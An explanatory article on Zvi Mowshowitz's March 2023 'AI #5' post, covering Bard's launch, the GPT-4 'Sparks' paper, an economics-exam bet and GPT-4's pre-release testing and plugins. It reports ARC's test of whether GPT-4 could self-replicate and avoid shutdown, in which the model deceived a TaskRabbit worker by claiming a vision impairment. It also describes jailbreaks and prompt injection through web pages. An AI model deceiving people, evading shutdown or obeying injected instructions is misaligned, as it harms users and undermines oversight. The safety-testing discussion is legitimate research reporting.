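# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #5: Level One Bard" and the days around the pause letter, March 2023

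## What is "AI #5: Level One Bard", and why did Bard disappoint?

"AI #5: Level One Bard" is a blog post from the end of March 2023, the fifth in the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly reviews of AI news. It covers about nine days, from the opening of Google's chatbot Bard on 21 March to the first reactions to an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. The title is a joke from role-playing games, in which a bard is a type of character and new characters start at level one.

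Mowshowitz came to AI from outside the field. In *Monthly Roundup #7* (2023) he says he had been a little famous twice, first as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering and then as a writer. *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (Greenberg, 2023), a podcast interview, treated AI as one of his several subjects. His weekly series began in February 2023 with *AI #1*, subtitled "Sydney and Bing". Microsoft had just added a chatbot, also called Sydney, to its search engine Bing, and it had threatened some users and declared its love to a New York Times reporter. Mowshowitz turned a browser window full of tabs about it into a roundup. He wanted the roundup to be readable without any background, and he left out most technical matters and most things more than a week old. He called himself "an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else" and warned that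 speed left him little time to get corrections from experts.

### Language models, RLHF and AGI

Bard and ChatGPT are both built on a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Google's launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), calls it a "prediction engine". Given a prompt, the program picks one word at a time from the words likely to come next. It does not always pick the most likely word, because that would make its answers dull, so the same question can get different answers. Nothing in this procedure checks a sentence against the facts, so the program can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. People in the field call these false statements hallucinations.

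A model fresh from this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or rank the model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Mowshowitz thought RLHF was bad for creativity, and he found an example that week. He had reported in *AI #4* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was about to withdraw an older model called code-davinci-002 on three days' notice, although a year's worth of research papers depended on it. He then learned that many users also preferred the old model because OpenAI had never trained it to act like a helpful assistant, which left it more flexible. OpenAI backed down and kept it available to researchers.

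Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ a good deal. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that OpenAI's new model GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI". Around the same time, Mowshowitz thought that models of this kind would probably not reach AGI, no matter how large developers made them.

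### The order of events

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, the successor to the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT. |
| 21 March | Mowshowitz publishes AI #4. About an hour later Google opens the waiting list for Bard. |
| 22 March | Microsoft researchers publish "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4. |
| 23 March | OpenAI announces plugins, through which ChatGPT can call outside services such as a calculator or a shop. |
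| A few days before the pause letter | The economist Tyler Cowen argues for pressing ahead with AI. Mowshowitz and Alexander reply. |
| 28–29 March | The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, makes its pause letter public. |
| 29 March | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues in Time that the letter asks for too little. |
| 30 March (most likely) | Mowshowitz publishes a post on the pause letter and, later the same day, AI #5. |

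*AI #5* came out after the pause letter, not around 23 March as some references say. Its opening lines mention the letter and say that Mowshowitz covered it "earlier today". That earlier post, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, comments on Yudkowsky's article, which came out on 29 March and refers to a letter "published today". The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FLI open letter* (2023) fits this timing, with a comment by Geoffrey Miller, a signatory, posted at 16:51 on 29 March. *AI #5* also calls AI #4 "last week's post", which would be odd if AI #4 had come out only two days earlier, as the 23 March date implies.

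So the post appeared on 29 March at the earliest. It doesn't mention the 31 March statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Bard would move to a stronger model. Mowshowitz would hardly have left that out after writing at length about the existing model's weakness. Thursday 30 March fits best. The mistaken date may well come from the letter itself, which is dated 22 March but became public a week later.

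### How the post is built

AI #5 has 31 numbered parts. The first is the table of contents, parts 2 to 23 deal mostly with what AI systems can do and how people use them, parts 24 to 30 deal mostly with safety, and the last is a collection of jokes. By safety Mowshowitz mainly means what he calls "AI NotKillEveryoneism", which is work to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity or takes control of its future. He separates this from worries about lost jobs or polluted public information, and in the companion post he complains that the pause letter mixes the two. His own grouping is also loose, since part 2, the first of the capabilities parts, is a warning against building agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions.

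Mowshowitz covered most of the week's biggest stories elsewhere. Plugins, the "Sparks" paper, Cowen's essay and the pause letter each got their own post, and he put off Yudkowsky's article until the following week. The weekly post covers what he calls "the tons of other stuff", including a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission about tools that help people deceive, a dog whose illness GPT-4 diagnosed after a vet had missed it, an essay by Bill Gates, and the suicide of a Belgian man after conversations with a chatbot. Many items get a line or two. Bard is the one major event he covers at some length in the weekly post, and it is the first of the parts he tells readers they should know about.

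He wrote fast and made three mistakes. He calls the pause letter the "FHI Open Letter" in the part on the journalist Jon Stokes, but FHI was the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford and a different organisation from FLI. He quotes the Microsoft paper's phrase in the opening as "sparks of artificial intelligence", leaving out "general", the word that made the paper provocative. An item about GPT-4 on hospital rounds also appears word for word in two parts of the post. The copy on the discussion site LessWrong, also headed *AI #5*, has the same mistakes. None of them changes an argument, but anyone who cites the post for a name or a title should check the original source.

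### What Mowshowitz found when he tried Bard

Google had shown LaMDA, its conversational model, in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it might spread false information. After ChatGPT's success, which began in November 2022, holding back put Google at a disadvantage. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and soon embarrassed itself when promotional material showed the chatbot giving a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, reported that the mistake contributed to a one-day fall of nearly 8% in the shares of Google's parent company, a loss of about $100 billion.

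Google therefore launched Bard cautiously on 21 March. It admitted people from a waiting list, and only in the United States and Britain. It capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, kept Bard on a separate site from its search engine, and added a button for checking answers with a search. In the announcement, Hsiao and Collins even included a mistake Bard had made when asked for easy indoor plants, where it got the scientific name of one wrong.

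Mowshowitz got access to Bard three hours after the waitlist opened. He liked it at once, then began to find things it could not do. When he asked why the winner of a presidential election had lost, Bard accepted the premise and explained the defeat. It said Bill Clinton lost in 1992 partly because of the Monica Lewinsky scandal, which became public in 1998. It also said George W. Bush ran into trouble in 2000 because of the 2001 recession and a war in Iraq that had not yet begun. This failure is easy to understand in a program that predicts text. The false premise is part of the text it has to continue, and accounts of lost elections are likely to mention scandals and recessions.

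When asked for stories in which Donald Trump is a lizard person, Bard supplied them and cited nonexistent articles from the Times and the Post as sources. It invented locations and walking routes between them. It also failed so badly at listing the US states that Mowshowitz at first thought the report on Twitter was fake. He repeated the request word for word, got a similar failure, and then made it worse. Yet Bard went on to name the 27 countries of the European Union in alphabetical order, and it listed the states correctly when asked simply "What are the US states?" Mowshowitz guessed that the problem was "cascading failures". This is plausible because Bard predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has already produced, so an early mistake can lead to others.

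Mowshowitz did find strengths in Bard. Its information was current, whereas GPT-4's training data stopped in September 2021, and it used a calculator without being told to. It often interpreted his requests correctly, and it helped his eight-year-old son with homework, "often close to optimally". He wrote that it often did fine for everyday purposes. Overall, though, he judged Bard "much less capable than GPT-3.5", the older of OpenAI's two current models, and added, "It isn't remotely close."

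These were one man's experiments over a few days. He kept no score and put only some of his questions to a rival model, and people on Twitter had already pointed out the most spectacular failure. Trials like this can establish that a chatbot sometimes fails at easy tasks, but they provide little evidence of how often. Because answers vary from one try to the next, we can't tell from the list of states whether the new wording helped or he was luckier the second time.

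Professional reviewers nevertheless ranked Bard much as Mowshowitz did. Sabrina Ortiz of ZDNET thought ChatGPT and Bing more capable overall, and David Pierce of The Verge found Bard's answers uninteresting and sometimes inaccurate. Simon Willison, a software developer who also got access within hours, was less critical. In *Google Bard is now live* (Willison, 2023), he wrote that Bard looked similar to ChatGPT and Bing. He noticed that it could evidently run web searches without showing them, which would explain the up-to-date answers that Mowshowitz liked.

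Mowshowitz called Bard fun, but Shirin Ghaffary of Vox called it "dry and uncontroversial", and Cade Metz of the New York Times found it more cautious than ChatGPT. They probably differed because they asked it different things, as Mowshowitz's prompts involved lizard people and rap battles.

### Why Google launched a weak model

Mowshowitz asked Bard what had gone wrong, but its answer would have been unreliable. After Bard wrongly claimed that Google had trained it on Gmail, Willison warned readers not to trust AI to talk accurately about itself, in a post of 22 March listed in his archive *March 2023* (2023).

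Google gave the better answer. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and Mowshowitz quotes Google's explanation that the much smaller model needed far less computing power, so the company could serve more users and collect more feedback. He attributes the passage only to "their announcement", but it comes from Pichai's announcement of 6 February, which told the public six weeks before the launch that the first Bard would use a small model. Hsiao and Collins, writing at the launch, mention only a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA" and promise more capable models over time.

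Mowshowitz thought the plan sensible. Google lacked the conversations that OpenAI had been collecting from ChatGPT's users since November, and to catch up quickly it needed as many users as possible. When several people objected that Google could not be short of computers, he replied that no company has unlimited computing power for language models, and that "all of Google's compute had plans." A smaller model would help because the work of producing one word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. A model one tenth the size can therefore serve about ten times as many people on the same machines. James Vincent of The Verge found Bard faster than ChatGPT and Bing, as one would expect of a smaller model.

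Mowshowitz cites a Business Insider report that Google employees were already testing a stronger version, known internally as "Big Bard", so the public Bard was probably not the best Google could do. He thought it reasonable to give the stronger version to staff and the weaker one to the public, since feedback from staff is more useful per conversation.

The waiting list fits his account less well. A company that wants as many users as possible does not usually make them queue, and Liedtke noted that Google would not say how many people it meant to admit. Liedtke's report offers fear of embarrassment as another motive. Billions of people reach the internet through Google's search engine, which carries most of its advertising business, so Google had more to lose than its rivals from a chatbot that misbehaved in public. This fear explains the queue and the capped conversations better than a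 shortage of chips does. It does not explain the small model, because a weaker model makes more mistakes, so both motives were probably at work.

Mowshowitz thought the plan made sense "so long as not too many people dismiss Bard out of hand." Ten days after the launch, Pichai announced that Bard would move to PaLM, a larger and more capable model. Google could evidently find the computing power once it wanted to, so the shortage had been a matter of priorities, much as Mowshowitz had said. The speed of the change also suggests that Bard's first impression had done more harm than Google expected.

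### The forecasts, and what became of Bard

Mowshowitz wrote that "Bard is going to cost $10/month," compared with $20 for the paid version of ChatGPT, but he gave no source. Two Google vice presidents told reporters at the launch that the company had not yet worked out how to make money from Bard, and it stayed free for as long as it had that name. Google first charged for a better version in February 2024, at about $20 a month, the same as OpenAI.

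His other forecast comes right after his comment on the price. He wrote that $10 was a joke for now, "but I think Google has what it takes." The forecast is difficult to get wrong because it has no date or measure. He had also hedged it a few paragraphs earlier, writing that if Google did not fix Bard, he would wish he had sold the Google shares he owned. If the forecast meant only that Google could build a chatbot people would pay for, it came true eleven months later.

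Bard gained some skill in mathematics and logic at the end of March 2023 and could help with programming in April. In May Google moved it to PaLM 2 and opened it to 180 countries. Mowshowitz titled his section on it in *AI #11* "Level Two Bard" and commented, "Maybe soon it will be a real boy." Reviewers remained unenthusiastic through the autumn. In December Google put a version of its new model, Gemini, into Bard, and on 8 February 2024 it renamed the chatbot Gemini too. Two weeks later Google had to suspend the chatbot's generation of images of people, after users showed that it was producing historically absurd ones, including Nazi soldiers of colour.

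The models caught up after that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, immediately topped LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of competing models, and stayed there for months. The chatbot still made confident errors under its new name. In February 2025, Google made a television advertisement for Gemini for each of the fifty states and had to correct the Wisconsin one, which contained a false statistic about gouda cheese. As of late 2026, the chatbot runs on the Gemini 4 family, and Google is among the makers of the strongest public models, along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

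## How close to general intelligence was GPT-4 judged to be?

The day after Bard opened, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen other Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a 154-page paper on GPT-4, a much stronger model than Bard. They wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Mowshowitz reviewed the paper in a companion post and concluded that GPT-4, though highly impressive, was not that close to AGI. AI #5 adds other kinds of evidence, including an economics exam, a creativity test and a question about employers that GPT-4 got wrong.

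### The experiments in the "Sparks" paper

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Microsoft's researchers could use GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Their early version handled only text. They judged it against a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had published in 1994, which describes a general mental capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience.

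Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck and colleagues had not seen GPT-4's training data and had to assume it contained every published benchmark. So they mostly devised their own tasks, in fields from mathematics and programming to law and psychology, and judged many of the answers themselves.

GPT-4 did well on a wide range of tasks. It solved 38% of programming problems at the first attempt, about the same share as human users of LeetCode, the practice site that had posted the problems after the model's main training. It kept track of the rooms in a text adventure and drew a map afterwards. It also called a search engine and a calculator when the researchers told it that it could. Mowshowitz thought this last test too leading, since a program that predicts text is likely to use an option the prompt has just offered. He was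 more impressed by GPT-4's advice on persuading people to get vaccinated against Covid-19, which he thought far better than what the public health authorities had done.

GPT-4 did badly at simple arithmetic. When the researchers asked it for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 88 instead of 92. On problems of this kind, it was right 58% of the time with single-digit numbers. Accuracy fell to 16% for numbers from 10 to 19, to 12% for numbers from 20 to 39, and to zero for numbers between 99 and 199. When the researchers told it to write down the intermediate steps before the answer, accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and to 90% for numbers up to 200.

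One of their examples, 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 = 41,170, shows why writing out the steps helps. A model that answers at once has to produce the first digit before it has written down either product. If it first writes 13,224 and 27,946, both numbers become part of the text it is continuing, and only the addition remains. Bubeck and colleagues took the failures as a sign that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. Mowshowitz suggested, more narrowly, that it could not do any step outside its context window, the text available to it. If so, a model can do better by writing more before it answers. Developers began using this approach in 2024, when they trained models to write out long chains of reasoning.

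GPT-4 also had trouble when an instruction went against a familiar pattern. The researchers gave it two functions that worked in reverse, one for fetching a character from a text and one for joining two texts. It used both as if they were the ordinary versions. It failed similarly when they asked for a poem whose last sentence repeated the words of the first in reverse order. The paper treats the poem as another failure of planning, but Mowshowitz suspected that GPT-4 did not handle "reverse" and "not" well.

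### Objections to the paper

Mowshowitz thought the researchers had set out to make a case, and wrote that their method seemed largely to be "look at all these tasks GPT-4 did well on." Their first example was a proof, in rhyming verse, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The training data must contain that proof many times, so the model only had to put a known text into rhyme, which language models do easily. He thought a poem that did not rhyme would have been harder. In AI #5 he reports that GPT-4 could produce an unrhymed poem if it first wrote a rhyming one and the user then asked whether it had met the assignment. He also remarked sarcastically on the researchers' employer: "conflict of interest? what's that?" He found useful details in the paper, but wrote that it did not "update me much in either direction."

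Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who had long criticised language models, was harsher. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asked whether a calculator or Siri would also count as an early and incomplete AGI. He objected most to OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's design and training data, which left outsiders unable to tell whether the model had solved a new problem or remembered an old one. They also could not repeat the experiments on the same model, because the public got a later version with more safety training. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University also saw the paper as an example of companies using the research format for publicity, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human like reasoning abilities*.

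Bubeck and colleagues had anticipated part of this, admitting in the paper that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal". Schreiner, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, quotes another caveat, in which they deny that GPT-4 comes close to doing everything a human can or that it has its own goals. He notes that this leaves the claim that GPT-4 has more general intelligence than older models, which few people disputed. The caveats also make the word "AGI" in the title hard to test, because if an early AGI may be unable to plan or multiply, it is difficult to say what result would have counted against the claim.

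### A proof that looked wrong

The comments under Mowshowitz's review show how hard it was to judge even a single answer. On page 40, the paper presents a proof by GPT-4 as correct. The problem, simplified from one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns a function g that maps positive numbers to positive numbers. For each x, there is exactly one y such that g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. GPT-4 had to prove, among other things, that g(x) ≤ x² for every x.

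GPT-4's proof assumed, for contradiction, that g(x) > x² for some x, and took y to be the partner of that x. It then stated that g(y) must be less than y², since otherwise g(x) + g(y) would be greater than 2xy, but it didn't explain why the sum would be greater. One reader commented that this "seems like complete nonsense" and called the proof wrong.

Two other readers supplied the missing step. A square is never negative, so (x − y)² ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives x² + y² ≥ 2xy. If g(x) > x² and g(y) ≥ y², then

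g(x) + g(y) > x² + y² ≥ 2xy,

which contradicts the choice of y. So g(y) < y², as GPT-4 had stated. The rest is short. Because g(y) + g(y) < 2y², the number y is its own partner. But x is a partner of y as well, since the condition stays the same when x and y change places. As y can have only one partner, x and y must be the same number, and that is impossible because g(x) is above x² while g(y) is below y².

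The first reader then withdrew the word "incorrect" and called the proof "incomplete". The reader still doubted that GPT-4 had understood the argument, partly because the model had also mixed up its variables.

Every short proof leaves steps out, and the person marking it has to decide whether the writer could have filled them in. A teacher can ask the student, but with GPT-4 there was only the text. A generous reader could easily pass a bad argument, and one sceptical reader failed a sound one. The same reader mentioned a published example from Minerva, an earlier mathematical model, that contained the false statement that the square of a real number is always positive (the square of zero is zero). The reader suggested giving a model each problem in two versions, one true and one slightly altered to make it false, and asking for a proof or a counterexample. A model that writes a plausible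 proof of anything would get the false versions wrong.

### The exam bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won more than twenty public bets, mostly by betting against dramatic predictions. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that new technologies overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time. A reader replied that anyone following this rule will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters.

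Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI trends, took the other side. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. If it earns an A or A− on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or mark is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

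GPT-4 came out two months later. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. An A started at 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-best score in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He did not concede, but put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

Mowshowitz thought Caplan should have expected this result, because in his view getting a program to pass at all is much harder than getting it from a D to an A. He explained that two questions asked what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in well-known pieces, and that GPT-4 got full marks on them by summarising the pieces. It then needed 40 of the other 80 points, and he was sure that the remaining questions closely resembled others in the training data.

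Barnett ran the exam separately and, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, gave the model 66. That total is close to Caplan's, but the marks for individual questions differ. GPT-4 got 17 out of 20 from Caplan and 8 from Barnett on a question about inflation and the minimum wage. Asked whether problems in the credit market should make a selfish person keener to stay in education, it answered "false" in Caplan's run and "true" in Barnett's, scoring 4 and 10 out of 10 respectively. Mowshowitz would also have answered "false", and he disputed Caplan's official answer. A single exam therefore gives only a rough measure, though both runs scored high enough for an A.

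Caplan then tested whether GPT-4 had simply seen his answers online. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he used an exam from a course he had never taught before, and GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. This rules out copying from his blog, but Mowshowitz's explanation remains possible because the training data may still hold plenty of similar economics questions by other people.

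In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), the interviewer told Caplan that an AI had already earned the five As it needed, but GPT-4 had taken only two of his exams by then. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still recorded that he had never lost a public bet. The bet runs until January 2029, but it is hard to see how he could win, given what models can do now.

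Losing would not commit Caplan to much about the economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he still expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Karnofsky wins that bet if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it.

### Creativity, incentives and calibration

Mowshowitz also reports a study that compared five AI systems with 100 people on the Alternative Uses Test, in which participants think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as trousers or a tyre. On a given task, 9.4% of the people scored higher than the best AI. The average person did slightly better than the average AI, and GPT-4 outscored the other models on all five tasks. Human and AI judges broadly agreed on the scores.

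He called it "a very strong performance" but admitted he could not say what it meant. The training data contains many stories in which people put objects to odd uses, and a model can score well by recalling them, though people recall such things too. The test measures how original an answer looks to the judges, which is weak evidence of whether a model could come up with a useful idea in a field where nobody has written the answer down.

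His own economics test went worse. The general counsel of the US National Labor Relations Board had announced that employers could no longer include blanket bans on criticism in severance agreements or require that the terms stay secret. Mowshowitz asked GPT-4 how employers would react. It mostly predicted no change, or improvements such as more work on "fostering a culture of trust". He does not state the answer he wanted, but it was presumably that employers would offer less severance pay because they would get less silence in return. He asked leading follow-up questions, but they did not help.

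Mowshowitz blamed RLHF. He thought people reward answers they like to hear, and that an accurate account of how people respond to incentives is often unwelcome. He cited a drop in GPT-4's score after RLHF in AP Macroeconomics, an exam for American high-school students. This is thin evidence, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7% across all its exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it, so a fall in one subject may be chance. Caplan's exam gives mixed evidence, as GPT-4 did well on the minimum wage but its answer on licensing car mechanics missed that licensing would raise their wages.

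The evidence that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration is much better. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% probability to each of a hundred answers, about eighty are right. On a set of multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.7 percentage points before the further training and 7.4 points after it, probably because training on prediction rewards accurate probabilities, whereas in RLHF people tend to favour a confident answer. AI #5 mentions the finding only in passing, but it mattered more than the creativity score for anyone relying on GPT-4, because the model's confidence had become less useful for spotting its mistakes.

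### Three forecasts and the models of 2026

By late 2026 AI models could do far harder work than an economics midterm. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, reports a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that would each take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone but able to search the literature and run its own programs, answered 98% correctly at less than $3 a problem. Because the problems were unpublished and had checkable answers, the test avoids the two main weaknesses of the "Sparks" experiments. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded in 2026 that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, which he had bet against the year before.

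The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computing with addition and multiplication that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument, so readers don't have to guess whether the author could have filled a gap, as they do with the proof on page 40.

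Bill Gates wrote in March 2023 that none of the recent breakthroughs "have moved us substantially closer to strong AI". GPT-4 impressed him, and he ranked its performance in an AP Biology test with his first sight of a graphical user interface in 1980. But he thought AI still could not control the physical world or set its own goals. Mowshowitz shared much of this scepticism. Gates was judging work already done, so we can already assess his claim, and it looks wrong now because the models that do research-level physics and mathematics came out of that line of work. He could still reply that these models pursue goals that people give them, and that strong AI requires more than this.

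Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive language models, the type behind Bard and ChatGPT. One of his arguments was that if every word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an n-word answer is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-word answer would be right 37% of the time and a 500-word answer less than 1% of the time. Marcus agreed with LeCun that GPT-4 was an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI.

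The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Bard's list of the US states seemed to fit this assumption, but the arithmetic in the "Sparks" paper did not, since GPT-4 was far more accurate when it wrote longer answers. Mowshowitz describes another counterexample, Reflexion, which greatly improved results on a programming test by having a model write down why it failed and try again.

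LeCun's forecast was for March 2028. With a little over a year left, the strongest public models are still language models, so he will almost certainly be wrong about their use. He was more accurate about their faults, because they still produce made-up facts and developers still cannot fully control them. In 2023, Mowshowitz accepted all of LeCun's complaints but expected, correctly so far, that people would use the models anyway unless someone quickly found something ten times better.

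His own forecast, that bigger models of the current kind would probably not be enough for AGI, is harder to score because it had no date and depends on what counts as the current kind. Besides making models bigger, developers added training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, long written reasoning, and tools. A commenter on his "Sparks" review had already quoted a prediction that reinforcement learning would be among the important additions. If these count as new methods, Mowshowitz was right that the methods of 2023 needed more than scale. His doubt looks weaker with each new model if they are only improvements to those methods. Nobody can settle the forecast until people agree on what AGI is, and the 1994 definition that Bubeck and colleagues chose did not bring them closer to agreement.

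## Was GPT-4 tested well enough before it was given tools?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It described the testing it did during those months in a system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Mowshowitz discussed at length in AI #4. Nine days after the release, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT look things up, run programs and use other companies' services. In AI #5, Mowshowitz remarked sarcastically that GPT-4 had been out for more than a week, "so this was a clear, safe, deliberate pace."

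### What the system card reports

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry and cybersecurity to law and education, to look for ways to make GPT-4 give harmful answers. They tested early versions, and OpenAI used their findings to train later ones. GPT-4's system card often shows an early answer beside one from the released version. When the testers asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered ideas and the released version refused.

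OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests mainly with RLHF, but it added a second source of reward. A copy of GPT-4 used written rules to classify answers as, for example, proper refusals, evasive refusals or harmful answers. The model in training earned a reward for refusing harmful requests. It also earned one for answering harmless requests, because the early version refused too many of them. By OpenAI's count, GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

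That figure leaves 18% of the older model's rate, and it covers only the kinds of request that OpenAI thought to test. OpenAI admits in the card that users could still get forbidden answers with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round the training. Mowshowitz expected jailbreaks to persist, so he thought this kind of training would never make a model meaningfully safe. He also saw a drawback to the refusals, since people who want to stop money laundering need to know how it works.

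Most of these tests concerned what GPT-4 might tell people. One tester connected it to a search of the scientific literature, a database of molecules, a planner for chemical synthesis and a tool for checking what suppliers sold. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used these tools to find similar compounds that anyone could order, and OpenAI warned that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Mowshowitz mistakenly attributed this experiment to the Alignment Research Center and did not find it especially frightening. But it was the test most like plugins, because the prompt described each tool in plain English and let GPT-4 choose among them.

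OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how GPT-4's release might speed up competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would each reduce this acceleration. OpenAI did not wait, but Mowshowitz gave the company credit for asking.

### The Alignment Research Center's test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Its staff put the model inside a simple looping program that let it write out its reasoning, run code and delegate jobs to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more money and set up more copies of itself. They also tested parts of this task separately, such as installing another language model on a new server or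 hiring people online for small jobs.

ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at this. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the model made things up, and its complicated plans often went wrong partway through. In one partial success that became famous, GPT-4 got a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

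Mowshowitz understood from the card that ARC had run the test with "no humans in the loop anywhere". This was wrong, at least for the CAPTCHA. *AI Finds A Way* draws on a fuller account from METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC's testing team, and reports that a person had suggested and helped with some of the steps. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie when a lie was useful, but poor evidence that it would have thought of hiring someone.

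Mowshowitz was pleased that the test had happened at all, and agreed with Christiano that it was practice for the institutions that would one day need to do this properly. But he thought it had come too early in GPT-4's development. ARC had tested weaker versions, and OpenAI then gave the model a longer context window and better problem-solving without having ARC check it again. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job). Mowshowitz expected users to do so soon, and to build better programs around the model than ARC's simple loop, out of curiosity or to make money. OpenAI conceded much of this in the system card, which states that a reliable judgement would need the final version and fine-tuning by ARC.

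Mowshowitz objected most to the word "probably" in the system card's conclusion that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet capable of replicating by itself. He wrote that nobody should release a model until "probably" had become "definitely", then softened this to "almost certainly", since no probability is exactly zero. John Wentworth, a safety researcher he quotes, wanted a wider margin, because developers may give a model internet access while they are still training it, and users find ways to make it more capable after release. A company that waits for a model to pass the whole test before it acts has therefore waited too long. No one had settled how wide the margin should be, and the pause letter soon called for shared safety protocols.

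A later test supports ARC's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a newer model, failed all 100 attempts at tasks of this kind, although it completed some of the steps. If GPT-4o could not complete them with the tools OpenAI provided, GPT-4 very probably could not have done so in March 2023. OpenAI was right about the model it released, but its only evidence at the time was a preliminary test of weaker versions.

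### How a plugin worked

A language model can only produce text, so another program has to carry out any action proposed in the text. Many online services already had a programming interface, or API, through which other programs could send them requests. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, explains that a developer could turn an API into a plugin by writing a short description of the service in plain English and documenting the requests it accepted.

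Suppose a user wanted a restaurant table for Friday. The process went like this:

1. The user switched on the plugin for OpenTable, a booking service, and ChatGPT added its description and documentation to the text the model read.
2. The user asked for a table. If the description seemed to fit, the model wrote a request to OpenTable before answering.
3. ChatGPT sent the request, and OpenTable returned a list of free tables.
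4. ChatGPT added the list to the conversation, and the model used it to write its answer.

Willison (2023) built a plugin for his own database software within a day. He found ChatGPT more interesting as a general-purpose tool with plugins, and thought the feature could launch a thousand start-ups or make them obsolete.

Twelve companies made the first plugins: Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Wolfram supplied reliable mathematics, which GPT-4 badly needed. Zapier connects a user's other applications, including email. OpenAI initially gave access to a small number of people from a waiting list.

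OpenAI ran two plugins itself and restricted both. Its web browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could read a website but not submit a form. This lowered the risk without removing it, partly because a web address can itself carry information out. The other plugin, a code interpreter, ran model-written programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, to limit the damage a faulty or malicious program could do outside it.

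OpenAI said its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The plugins could also carry out prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the model in text it will read. For example, a web page might contain a line telling the model to forward the user's emails. The model receives the page and the user's request in one stream of text, and it has no certain way to tell which instructions to follow.

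### Did plugins add any danger?

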